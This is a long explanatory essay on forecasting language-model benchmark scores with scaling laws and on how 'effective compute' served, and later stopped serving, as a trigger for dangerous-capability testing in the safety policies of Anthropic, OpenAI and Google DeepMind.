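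For MMLU, Bhagia and colleagues calculated the loss on the text of each option and counted the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer. They forecast this score to within 1.3 per cent. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt instead lists the options and the model answers with a letter. Models cannot do this until they have several billion parameters, so the ladder models would have scored close to chance. Bhagia and colleagues describe scores in this format as harder to extrapolate.

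Two tasks, BoolQ and Winogrande, were left out because their results were noisy. Omitting them made the method look only slightly better. Their reported errors for the smaller target were 1.8 and 8.9 per cent respectively, and including them leaves the average relative error just under 6 per cent. BoolQ's error was small by luck, because two larger errors largely cancelled. The forecast of the loss was off by 11.4 per cent, and the second stage was off by 4.3 per cent even when given the actual loss.

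The choice of loss for the forecast's intermediate step matters more. For the larger target on MMLU, the error was 0.7 per cent using the loss on the correct answers, 5.0 per cent using the loss on general web text from C4, and 20.2 per cent using a measure that also takes the wrong answers into account. For the smaller target on ARC-Challenge, the errors were 16.9, 1.4 and 21.3 per cent, in the same order. Someone who picked the best measure for each task after testing the targets would report errors of 0.7 and 1.4 per cent, but a developer making a registered forecast has to pick beforehand.

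Bhagia and colleagues suggest a way to tell in advance which tasks will be hard to forecast. They measured how much the loss on each task fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of a 1.3-billion-parameter ladder model. Across ten tasks, this fluctuation correlated at 0.82 with the error in the second stage. But most of the correlation comes from Winogrande, which had both the noisiest loss and the largest error. Without it, the correlation in their published figures falls to about 0.33, so the measure may identify the worst case without reliably ranking the other tasks.

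### Forecasting the score directly from compute

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) argue that two-stage forecasts compound the errors of each stage. Their team, at Apple, goes straight from compute to the score:

1. For multiple-choice tests, rescale the score Q so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1: Q′ = (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random)
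2. Fit a power law to the logarithm of the score: −log(Q) = A/C^α, with Q′ in place of Q for multiple-choice tests.
3. Put in the target's compute and convert the result back into a score.

The formula has only two constants but gives an S-shaped curve. If α is 0.2 and a model scores 30 per cent, models with 10, 100 and 1,000 times the compute will score 47, 62 and 74 per cent. Models with a tenth and a hundredth of the compute will score 15 and 5 per cent. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast used the same kind of power law for the average of the log pass rates. Krajewski and colleagues instead take the logarithm of the average score, so they forecast the percentages that appear in tables of results.

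They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and forecast runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 points in one comparison and 1.5 in another. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. Two-stage forecasts from the same models had average errors of 4.4 points with a straight line in the second stage and 4.7 with an S-shaped curve.

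Bhagia and colleagues had also tried to forecast scores in a single step, with an average error of more than 30 points. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Bhagia's targets were much further from the models in the fit and were trained on more text per parameter than any ladder model. The Apple result is good evidence for a direct fit over a short distance, but that advantage may not hold at an extrapolation factor of 200.

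The Apple team compared their power law with a formula from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* that allows one break. The formula with a break fit the smaller runs more closely, but its average error on the larger runs was 2.5 points, compared with 2.0 for the power law. Each formula did better on six of the twelve benchmarks.

They kept all twelve benchmarks for the main test, but excluded from the fit any run that scored less than 5 points above chance. They found that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. When they trained models on C4 alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance, and they fitted the law only to the eight benchmarks on which models scored clearly above chance.

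An extension of the law covers models trained on different amounts of text per parameter, and its average error on held-out runs was 1.8 points. Another version forecasts the chance of solving a HumanEval problem within several attempts, and its average error was 2.8 points.

### Forecasting from scores on other benchmarks

Training a family of models for every forecast is expensive. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used public models instead. Models from different developers do not follow a common curve against compute, because some developers get more from the same compute than others. The researchers therefore replaced compute with a measure of general capability:

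1. Collect the scores of many models on standard benchmarks, such as MMLU and HellaSwag.
2. Use principal component analysis, a method for summarising correlated measurements, to reduce each model's scores to three numbers, S. These captured about 97 per cent of the variation between models.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that gives the error rate on a new task from S: E = hσ(β·S + α), where σ is the logistic function and h, β and α are fitted constants.
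4. Calculate S for a stronger model from its benchmark scores, and read off its expected error rate on the new task.

For the held-out test, Ruan and colleagues collected 77 models from 21 families. They fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and tested the curves on the other 30, which were trained with up to 75 times as much. The main tasks were four that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The forecasts were much more accurate than forecasts based on compute.

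On the arithmetic tasks, too many of the 47 models already had nearly perfect scores. The researchers therefore cut the compute limit to a quarter of its original value and removed GSM8K from the benchmarks used to calculate S. They made these changes after seeing the results, but the changes made the test harder.

They also forecast the performance of AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps. On two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, they held out the top 10 per cent of models, a very small test set that included GPT-4, and forecast their scores accurately. When they held out 20 per cent of the models on AgentBench, the forecasts were somewhat too low.

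#### The predictions registered in May 2024

The researchers published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them on new models four months later. The one for unscrambling words was

log(Y/(1 − Y)) = 2.00 × log₁₀(C) − 6.11

Y is the score, and C is the compute, in units of 10²¹ FLOP, that a Llama 2 model would need to match the new model's capability. The formula gives a score of about 9 per cent when C is 84 and about 44 per cent when C is 840.

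By September 2024, developers had released 20 suitable models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B. Ruan and colleagues report that their forecasts for the four emergent tasks were accurate. They call their forecasts for school mathematics problems without written reasoning "a bit off", but better than those based on compute. These forecasts are a better public record than OpenAI's for GPT-4 because anyone could read the formulas before the new models appeared. But Ruan and colleagues did not register a tolerance for error, and the paper shows the errors in charts.

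The registered forecasts were also easier than a forecast for an untrained model. To forecast how well Llama 3.1 405B would unscramble words, the researchers used its scores on the standard benchmarks, so Meta had to train it first. The result supports claims about a trained model that its developer has not tested on the task. In July 2024, the researchers revised the paper to make clear that the forecasts depend on benchmark scores, not compute.

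A developer could forecast S before training, because it rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of compute within each family, but the registered test did not cover forecasting S. In a separate analysis, the researchers forecast scores from compute within a single family and typically needed at least five models. Even with that many, their forecasts for each of the two families they tried, Qwen1.5 and OPT, were accurate on one task and poor on another.

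### How many tasks follow a predictable trend?

The forecasts described so far came from researchers proposing a method, so they are a poor guide to how often forecasting works in general. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks in Gadre's data, including the 29 that Gadre's team had left out of the main analysis. They counted a task as predictable if the scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, like the exponential in Gadre's second step.

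Only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent, met this standard. On the other 28, as loss fell, performance got worse, changed direction, improved with a lot of scatter, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose steeply. The main text sets no numerical threshold for a close fit, so another reader might sort a few tasks differently.

Even when small models score above chance on a task, the trend may not be steady. Small models did well enough on CommonsenseQA to pass Gadre's 10-point rule, but Lourie, Hu and Cho found that its trend changed direction.

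They also showed that the choice of validation text, on which researchers measure the loss, can reverse a comparison. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the validation text came from C4. When the validation text was code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed to improve sooner. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve with C4 as the validation text, but the C4 models appeared much better with code. The models and their task scores were the same with both validation texts. The results probably differed because the C4 models had seen less code, so they had a higher loss on it for the same task score.

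This is a serious problem for anyone comparing training texts. It affects a forecast for one fixed training text less, because the developer can use the same validation text for the small models and the target model.

Their last test compared Gadre's models with 200 checkpoints from another project, DataDecide, using C4 as the validation text for both. Of the ten tasks the projects shared, three had different trends:

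| Task | Gadre's models | DataDecide models |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Changes direction | Close to a straight line |
| BoolQ | A visible trend | No trend |
| MMLU | Improves | Improves, with a different shape and amount of noise |

The BoolQ difference arose because the DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of losses to show a trend. Gadre's version of CommonsenseQA offered fewer answer choices, which may explain the difference there. Small details of a test can evidently change the shape of the curve, so a developer cannot assume that a trend from someone else's paper will hold.

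#### Is a straight line too narrow a standard?

Performance on a task may still be predictable even if it doesn't follow a straight line. The ladder, the Apple law and the observational laws all use S-shaped curves, which can describe a score that stays flat and then rises. Krajewski and colleagues cite Lourie, Hu and Cho among those who consider forecasts of task scores unreliable, and present their own results as a challenge to that view.

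Lourie, Hu and Cho recognise that such scores may follow an S-shaped curve, but count them as irregular because the curve is hard to extrapolate. Whether it is hard depends on where the small models fall on the curve. If they are all on the flat part, as Du's models are above a loss of 2.2, many S-shaped curves fit equally well. Once a few models have begun to rise above chance, the data can constrain the curve much better. Ruan's successful forecasts often relied on models only slightly above chance.

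The reply is therefore evidence against treating the 39 per cent as the share of tasks that anyone could ever forecast. Most of Gadre's models were also very small, and some tasks that showed no trend might show one in larger models. But the Apple results do not refute the meta-analysis, because they cover only twelve popular benchmarks, extrapolate a short distance and leave scores near chance out of the fits. Lourie, Hu and Cho limit their conclusion to current practice and say that better techniques may overcome the difficulties.

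### Methods from 2026

Three newer methods try to improve on fixed formulas, though each forecasts something different. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped formula. It also worked for model families and tasks that were not in its training data. Because it needs earlier scores, it seems best suited to a training run already under way.

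Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, forecast the score that developers can reach with a given amount of training compute and current post-training methods. They used about 7,000 checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks to estimate a boundary that only a small, preset share of models should exceed. They then checked whether the boundary for earlier models held for later ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models that exceeded the boundary differed from the preset share by less than 2 percentage points.

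The capability boundary is an estimate of how good a model might be if its developer uses the best available methods, which is closer to what a safety team needs than a forecast of average performance. But on mathematical reasoning the boundary kept rising, so an estimate based on earlier models would have been too low for later ones. A team relying on such an estimate would need to know in advance which abilities were about to improve in this way.

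*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses tasks on which small models score close to zero. The researchers give the models hints that make the questions easier, then fit one law, L(C, H), where C is compute and H is the level of hinting. They fit it to the smallest models in a family at every hint level and set H to 0 to forecast how larger models will do without hints. One of their tests uses GSM8K and the Delphi models that Marin trained.

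If a small model solves 1 per cent of the problems without hints but 20 or 50 per cent with them, the hinted scores could show progress that does not appear in the ordinary score. The method needs a further bridge principle, that the relation between hinted and unhinted performance stays the same as models grow. But a model might learn to use hints well before it can solve a problem alone. The researchers note that not every combination of model family and benchmark makes an informative test. The paper's main text presents a subset of the combinations, and an appendix presents the full set.

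### Which tasks were chosen, and when?

The table brings together the main tests on larger models.

| Study | Models in the fit | Extrapolation factor | Tasks | Error on larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | 6, up to 1.4 billion parameters | 24 for the score | Average of 17, from 46 | 0.05 to 2.94% of the average error rate |
| Bhagia and colleagues | 16, up to 1.3 billion parameters | About 80 and 200 | 8, with 2 left out | 3.8 and 4.2 points |
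| Krajewski and colleagues | Runs up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP | Up to 6.7 | 12 | 1.5 or 2.0 points |
| Ruan and colleagues | 47 public models | Up to 75, using the target's benchmark scores | 4 emergent tasks in the main test | Lower than for forecasts from compute |

These tests are more demanding when the researchers had to forecast a larger change. If the best small model scores 40 per cent and the target model scores 60, an error of 4 points is a fifth of the gain. If the target scores 45, the same error is most of the gain, and assuming no improvement would have been almost as accurate. A forecast should therefore be reported with the best small model's score.

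A bigger weakness is how these teams selected tasks. Most gave reasons for excluding some, but Gadre's rule depended on scores, Bhagia's on noise, and Ruan's on which tasks would make an interesting test. Only Ruan's forecasts for later models have a public record showing that the formulas were fixed before the outcomes were known. To judge how reliable a forecast for a new task is, a developer needs the success rate across all the tasks they might have to forecast, including those a team would normally drop.

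These rules probably exclude tasks that involve dangerous capabilities. Of the four studies, Ruan's work on agents comes closest to covering one, since a cyberattack, for example, would require an AI system to act over many steps. However, AgentBench and AgentBoard measure general competence at multi-step tasks, and a forecast of an overall agent score cannot be used to tell whether the model can carry out a particular attack.

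A dangerous task may also be too hard for every small model. Gadre's 10-point rule would then remove it, and the Apple team would have no runs to fit. The test may also be short. If it has 50 questions and the model's true score is 20 per cent, the standard error is nearly 6 points, which is larger than any average error the table gives in points. A developer could still make a useful forecast by choosing the dangerous task first, testing small models on easier or hinted versions, and registering a forecast for the full task even if the fit looks poor.

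## What does effective compute measure, and can it stand in for testing?

The scaling argument assumes that the developer builds the target model in the same way as the small ones (premise 4), but developers keep improving their methods. A better design can lower the loss without any extra compute, and the old curve then gives the wrong forecast. Effective compute is an attempt to keep the old curve by adjusting the figure that goes into it:

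effective compute = physical compute × efficiency multiplier

Physical compute is the number of operations the developer ran. The multiplier is the compute an older reference method would need to reach the same performance, divided by the compute the new method used.

Starting in 2023, three leading developers adopted policies that used growth in effective compute to decide when to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

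### Two ways to get the figure

The developer with three small models found that loss followed L = 2C⁻⁰·¹ + 1.5, with C in units of 10²⁰ FLOP. Suppose the developer now trains a model by a new method with 10²² FLOP, and its loss is 2.63 instead of the 2.76 on the old curve. Solving the old formula for compute gives

C_eff = ((L − 1.5)/2)⁻¹⁰

At a loss of 2.63, effective compute (C_eff) is about 300 units, or 3 × 10²² FLOP. The old method would have needed three times as much compute to reach that loss, so the multiplier is 3.

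This calculation requires a measured loss, so the developer can do it only after training has begun. For a model not yet trained, the developer must multiply the planned compute by a multiplier measured on other models. With a multiplier of 3, a planned 10²⁵ FLOP becomes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute, and the forecast loss drops from 2.13 to 2.07. This forecast also assumes that a multiplier measured at 10²² FLOP still applies at 10²⁵.

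### How researchers estimate the multiplier

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured efficiency gains in image recognition. They looked for networks that matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network, with less training compute. By 2019, the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 44, or a factor of about 1.7 per year. The comparison requires only two systems with the same score, so it doesn't depend on a scaling law.

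Hernandez and Brown then combined the efficiency gain with the growth of physical compute. The largest AI experiments of 2018 used about 300,000 times as much compute as those of 2012, and efficiency improved about 25 times in the same period, so they estimated that effective compute grew about 7.5 million times. This figure is less certain than the factor of 44 because they measured the efficiency gain on networks that only had to match AlexNet, then applied it to vastly larger experiments.

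Exact matches are harder to find among published language models. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues therefore fitted a scaling law to more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023. In simplified form, they took the Chinchilla formula and let each parameter and each token of training text become more valuable every year:

L = E + A/(N × gᵗ)ᵅ + B/(D × hᵗ)ᵝ

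Here t is the number of years since the start of the period, and g and h are the factors by which each parameter and each token become more useful per year. Because C ≈ 6ND, the multiplier grows by a factor of g × h each year. If a year of progress made each parameter as useful as 1.4 old ones and each token as useful as 2 old ones, the multiplier would grow by a factor of 2.8.

Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 each year (1.8 to 5.3).

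Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used the same 2.8 to estimate overall progress in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a set of safety commitments. It multiplied 2.8 by 4.2 for yearly growth in physical compute and by 3 for improvements in post-training, which gives about 35 times a year. Anthropic called the factor of 3 an informal estimate.

### One multiplier at every scale?

In the formula above, g and h depend only on the date, so a small model and a large one from the same year get the same multiplier. That would be right if new methods shifted the whole curve sideways, but a new method can also change its slope. Suppose the exponent on the developer's curve changes from −0.10 to −0.11 and everything else stays the same.

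| Physical compute (FLOP) | Loss, old method | Loss, new method | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 3.50 | 3.50 | 1.0 |
| 10²² | 2.76 | 2.71 | 1.6 |
| 10²⁵ | 2.13 | 2.06 | 3.2 |
| 10²⁸ | 1.82 | 1.76 | 6.3 |

A developer who measured the multiplier at 10²² FLOP would underestimate the effective compute of the 10²⁵ FLOP model by half, and one who tested the new method only on the smallest model would conclude that it was worthless.

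Hans Gundlach and colleagues found evidence of this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They estimated that Ho's work implies an efficiency gain of about 22,000 times from 2012 to 2023, then tried to account for it one innovation at a time. The innovations they tested in small-scale experiments explained less than a factor of 10, and they estimated from a survey of the literature that the ones they hadn't tested added less than another factor of 10.

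Experiments at several scales explained much of the rest. Transformers improved faster with compute than LSTMs, the type of network many earlier language models used, so the advantage of switching grew with scale. Allowing for this, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of about 6,930, most of it from the switch to transformers. They found that many of the other innovations they tested had little effect on the slope. A constant multiplier may therefore be a fair approximation for a series of small improvements but a poor one when a developer changes to a different kind of model.

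The earlier comparison of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's advice gives another reason to expect this. Their recommended model sizes move further apart as compute grows, so the gain from following the better advice should grow too. A design that is worse at small scale can even become the better one at large scale, as in the comparison of training designs that extrapolated badly from small runs. Its multiplier is then below 1 at small scale and above 1 at large scale.

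Small training runs may not show whether one design will overtake another at larger scale. Lourie and colleagues could not tell from their small runs whether post-norm transformers would eventually overtake pre-norm ones, so the effective compute multiplier between the two at large scale is also uncertain.

### One multiplier for every task?

Hernandez and Brown also looked at tasks other than image recognition. In translation, a transformer surpassed an earlier system three years later with 61 times less compute. That is an efficiency gain of about 3.9 times a year, compared with 1.7 for image recognition. These are single comparisons, but they give no reason to expect the same rate across tasks.

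Language models do many tasks, so a new model can have different multipliers for different tasks. This is especially likely when the training text changes. For example, compared with ordinary web pages, the educational web pages that Mayilvahanan and colleagues used had a multiplier of about 1 for loss on general text, but the multiplier for loss on test answers must have been well above 1.

Anthropic planned to track effective compute on a weighted combination of datasets relevant to dangerous capabilities, such as coding and science datasets. This is better than using general text, but an average can hide a large gain in one area. Suppose a new model has an eightfold effective compute gain on biology and none on coding. If the two have equal weight and Anthropic averages the logarithms, the combined gain is about 2.8 times, below the fourfold threshold it used to trigger testing. Anthropic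 did not publish the weights and called the choice of method an open research question.

### Which reference curve?

A developer also has to choose the curve that converts loss into compute. Two curves fit the three small models almost equally well, one with an irreducible loss of 1.5 and the other with 1.0. Suppose the last model the developer tested for dangerous capabilities had a loss of 2.23, and a new one has a loss of 2.13. Effective compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 on the first curve and 3.1 on the second. If a fourfold increase triggers testing, the new model would need it under the first curve but not the second.

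The problem can be worse near the irreducible loss. Under DeepMind's Chinchilla constants, reaching a loss of 1.80 takes roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated the constants and found an irreducible loss of 1.82. Under their estimate, no amount of compute would reach 1.80, so effective compute is undefined for a model with that loss.

Keeping one reference method for many years creates a different problem. If the multiplier triples every year, it reaches 243 after five years, and a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP then has an effective compute of 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Nobody has trained a model with that much compute by the old method, so the comparison is with a model that has never existed. A developer can avoid this by comparing each model only with the one before it and multiplying the gains together. But errors then compound, and five successive estimates that are each 20 per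 cent too low make the total about two-thirds too low.

### From 3 to 60 times a year

Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency have spread out since 2024.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3 times (1.8 to 5.3) | Compute needed to reach a given loss, 2012 to 2023 |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | About 6 times (1 to 50) | Compute needed to reach a given level of capability |
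| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), December 2025 | 16 to 60 times | Compute needed to catch up with a capability that an earlier model has already reached |

These three figures do not all measure the same quantity, so the rise from 3 to 60 does not show that progress became twenty times faster. Better training text or post-training can improve a model's capabilities even when its loss on ordinary text barely changes. Matching an existing capability can also be much easier than reaching it first, because the later developer knows it is possible, may know roughly how to get it, and may be able to train on the stronger model's output. The estimate from MIRI, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, is therefore more relevant to how quickly a capability spreads than to how quickly the best models improve.

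Epoch's range matters as much as its central figure. It runs from no algorithmic improvement to a 50-fold improvement per year.

The table shows how quickly effective compute would reach different limits if physical compute grew fivefold each year. The yearly growth rates multiply, so with a multiplier that grows threefold each year, effective compute would grow 15-fold. It would then rise fourfold in log 4 / log 15 of a year, or about six months.

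| Yearly growth in multiplier | Combined yearly growth | Months to 2x | Months to 4x | Months to 6x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 times | 5.2 | 10.3 | 13.4 |
| 3 times | 15 times | 3.1 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| 6 times | 30 times | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| 60 times | 300 times | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

Raising the multiplier from 3 to 60 only halves the time effective compute takes to grow fourfold, because that time depends on the logarithm of the growth rate. A safety team can therefore make a reasonably good plan for how often to test despite the uncertainty. But if it tests at fixed six-month intervals, effective compute will have grown 3.9 times between tests at the lowest of the three rates, 5.5 times at the middle one and 17 times at the highest. The 60 should count as an extreme case, since it comes from catching up.

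### Testing at every 2x, 4x or 6x

Anthropic made effective compute part of a safety policy in September 2023. The policy's first version (Anthropic, 2023) defined it as roughly the compute needed to train a model without any improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques, and gave test-set loss as an example of how to track it. Anthropic committed to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even mid-training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

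The fourfold interval was part of a larger plan to keep models from becoming dangerous between tests. Anthropic aimed to design tests that would reveal warning signs while a model still had only a sixth of the effective compute at which it would be dangerous. If a model fell just short of showing those signs at one test, its effective compute could quadruple before the next and still be below the dangerous level. The plan also left some room for training to continue during testing. Anthropic expected that more dangerous models might need testing each time their effective compute doubled.

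In its initial *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI planned to test as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a "major algorithmic breakthrough". The framework did not define effective compute. Listing breakthroughs separately is odd, since effective compute is supposed to include algorithmic improvements, but it is a sensible precaution if the measure might miss one.

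Google DeepMind said in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 that it aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. If effective compute grew a thousandfold, a developer would test about ten times if it tested at every doubling, five times at every fourfold increase, and four times at every sixfold increase. None of the three companies published evidence that its interval was short enough.

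#### The 2025 version of Anthropic's rule

By May 2025, when version 2.2 of its policy took effect, Anthropic had turned the interval into a way of deciding which models needed full testing. A model needed it if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive a comprehensive assessment, which meant meeting at least one of two conditions:

1. On automated tests in areas relevant to the risks, it performed as well as if effective compute had grown by 4 times or more.
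2. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated.

A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, though a designated officer could still order a full assessment. The first condition covered gains in a pretrained model, and the second covered improvements made after pretraining. Anthropic measured the second in calendar time because it had no metric for these improvements.

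A model could come close to both limits without reaching either. Anthropic informally estimated that post-training gains were equivalent to multiplying effective compute by 3 each year, or by about 1.7 in six months. A model just short of both limits could therefore have improved by the equivalent of a nearly sevenfold increase since the last full assessment. The new schedule thus allowed more than the sixfold margin, whereas the original three-month interval allowed about 5.3 times, which was within it.

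Anthropic had already dropped the fixed margin in October 2024. According to its explanation at the time, which is still on its policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026), its tests in one area had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold margin, and its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. It had relied on observations and rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought this posed little risk while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

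Anthropic lengthened the interval because it found that testing every three months pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. A poor test every three months can easily miss more than a good one every six. In version 2.2, Anthropic also asked for informal forecasts of how much further training would improve test results before the next round. This was its most explicit statement of the bridge principle, though it acknowledged that the forecasts were not yet reliable enough to support judgements about risk.

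### What replaced the triggers

| Developer | Earlier trigger | Later arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than 2x, or a major breakthrough (2023) | Tests before covered deployments (2025) |
| Anthropic | 4x, or a fixed period (2023 to 2025) | Regular risk reports, and extra analysis of significantly more capable models (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | 6x, or three months of fine-tuning (2024) | Regular evaluation of its most powerful models (2025) |

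Of the two companies that began using effective-compute triggers in 2023, OpenAI was the first to drop them. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies instead to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards do not address. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release, AI agents that substantially advance the frontier even if only its own staff use them, and minor updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. OpenAI said it revised the framework partly because advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before.

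Under the new rule, using only 1.9 times the effective compute of the last model no longer exempts a released model from testing. For a model still in training, OpenAI selects a version to test if its forecasts and threat models suggest a severe risk before release. OpenAI therefore still has to predict the risk from an untested model, but the framework no longer contains a number that outsiders could check.

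Whether effective compute can stand in for testing matters more when a model might be dangerous before its release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's highest level of concern for cybersecurity. It said it was strengthening its safeguards at every stage of training. OpenAI (2026) had confirmed in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

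Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, mentions the fourfold trigger only in its record of past changes. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model used internally, it publishes the analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

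The 2026 policy does not define "significantly" with a number. This lets Anthropic respond to a gain on one dangerous task even if that gain would barely change an average. It also makes it harder for an outsider to say that Anthropic should have published an analysis and did not.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 version likewise replaced the multiple with a commitment to evaluate its most powerful models regularly. The company said it might test more often, or adjust the scores that trigger an alert, if progress became too fast for its safety margin.

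Developers who sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to carry out lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points, which they can define by time, training compute, stage of development or other measures. A developer could choose a fourfold rise in effective compute as a trigger, but the code does not require that or any other multiple.

#### Why the law counts physical compute

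Laws that identify high-risk models by their compute generally use physical compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how OpenAI meets such laws in Europe and California, notes that the company's own Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

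A regulator can check physical compute from records of the hardware and the training run, without agreeing on a reference curve. But as algorithms improve, models trained below a fixed threshold become more capable. If the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and efficiency triples each year, a developer can match a model trained at the threshold with 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years later. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the developer needs only 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP. A threshold in effective compute would not go out of date in this way, but developers and regulators could disagree about whether any model near the threshold crosses it.

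### Is the measure circular?

Anthropic's 2025 glossary describes effective compute as a "scaling trend-based metric" that accounts for FLOP and algorithmic improvements. A critic can object that this is circular, because the developer finds a model's effective compute by measuring its performance and looking up the compute that the scaling trend assigns to that performance. The model then lies on the trend by definition, since a higher loss would only have given it a lower effective compute.

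The objection is correct about one possible use of the measure, as evidence for the scaling law. If the developer calculated effective compute from a set of losses, a chart of those same losses against effective compute does not test the law in Mayo's sense, so it cannot support it.

A developer can avoid circular reasoning by calculating effective compute from one set of results and using it to predict another. Ruan and colleagues did something similar when they used models' benchmark scores, expressed as equivalent Llama 2 compute, to forecast scores on other tasks. Those forecasts could have failed, so their success supports using one capability scale for models built by different methods.

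Before a model is trained, the developer has no performance to convert into effective compute, so they have to calculate it from planned physical compute and an estimated multiplier. This isn't circular, but the forecast could be wrong because it requires both the scaling law and the multiplier to hold at the larger scale. After training, the developer can calculate a figure that matches the model's performance. Because both figures are called effective compute, it is easy to treat the forecast as if it were as reliable as the figure calculated after training.

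#### The reply that it is only a trigger

Anthropic used effective compute mainly to decide when to run other tests, and did not use it to show that its models followed a scaling law. The measure can be useful for this without being exact. If it prompts testing too early, the developer spends some time on an unnecessary assessment. The other tests determine whether the model is dangerous, so an error in the reference curve does not affect their results.

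On the developer's curve, a fourfold rise in effective compute is the same as a 13 per cent fall in reducible loss, so Anthropic could have written its rule as a fall in loss without mentioning effective compute. It is not circular to test a model again when its performance on relevant text has improved by a set amount.

How much the choice of curve matters depends on the use. Every falling curve puts a lower loss above a higher one, so all of them agree on which of two models has more effective compute. They disagree about the distance between the two. Anthropic used the measure in three ways in 2025, and these ways depend on the distances to very different degrees:

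| Use in Anthropic's 2025 policy | What the curve has to get right |
|---|---|
| Pause training if a new model reaches 1x the effective compute of one that needs stronger security not yet in place | Only the order of the two models |
| Carry out a full assessment at 4x | The distance over a short range |
| Treat about 1,000x growth in one year as a dangerous acceleration of AI research | The distance over a very long range |

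The 1x rule is the least open of the three to the charge of circularity, although an average over several datasets could still rank two models in the wrong order for a particular danger. The 1,000x rule is the most vulnerable because Anthropic obtained it by squaring its estimate of 35 times a year and rounding, which magnifies any error in the estimate. If the normal rate were 20 times a year, two years' progress would be 400 times.

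Anthropic still uses this idea in its 2026 policy, which gives an illustrative growth rate of 9x a year, so doubling the rate of progress would mean 81x a year. But the threshold itself now concerns progress in "aggregate capabilities", and Anthropic says the threshold has been difficult to put into practice.

#### When the trigger does not go off

The reply works well for models that reach the trigger, since they go on to full testing, but less well for models that do not. Under the 2025 rule, a model that met neither condition needed no further testing, so a low effective compute figure took the place of a test result. The developer relied on the claim that no dangerous capability would appear within a fourfold increase in effective compute.

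That claim is about task performance, which can change within a small range of loss. On some tasks that Du and colleagues studied, models start to do better than chance only when their loss falls below 2.2. On the developer's curve, a fall in loss from 2.25 to 2.16 corresponds to a 3.6-fold increase in effective compute. If the last tested model were at 2.25 and the new one at 2.16, the last tested model would have scored at chance on such a task and the new one would have started to improve, but the trigger would not have gone off.

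The original sixfold margin was meant to handle such cases by making the tests give early warning. To establish it, Anthropic would have needed to know how performance on the dangerous task changed with effective compute, which its techniques could not predict with confidence. A margin based on easier versions of the task might have worked, but it would also have needed evidence that models succeed at the easier versions first.

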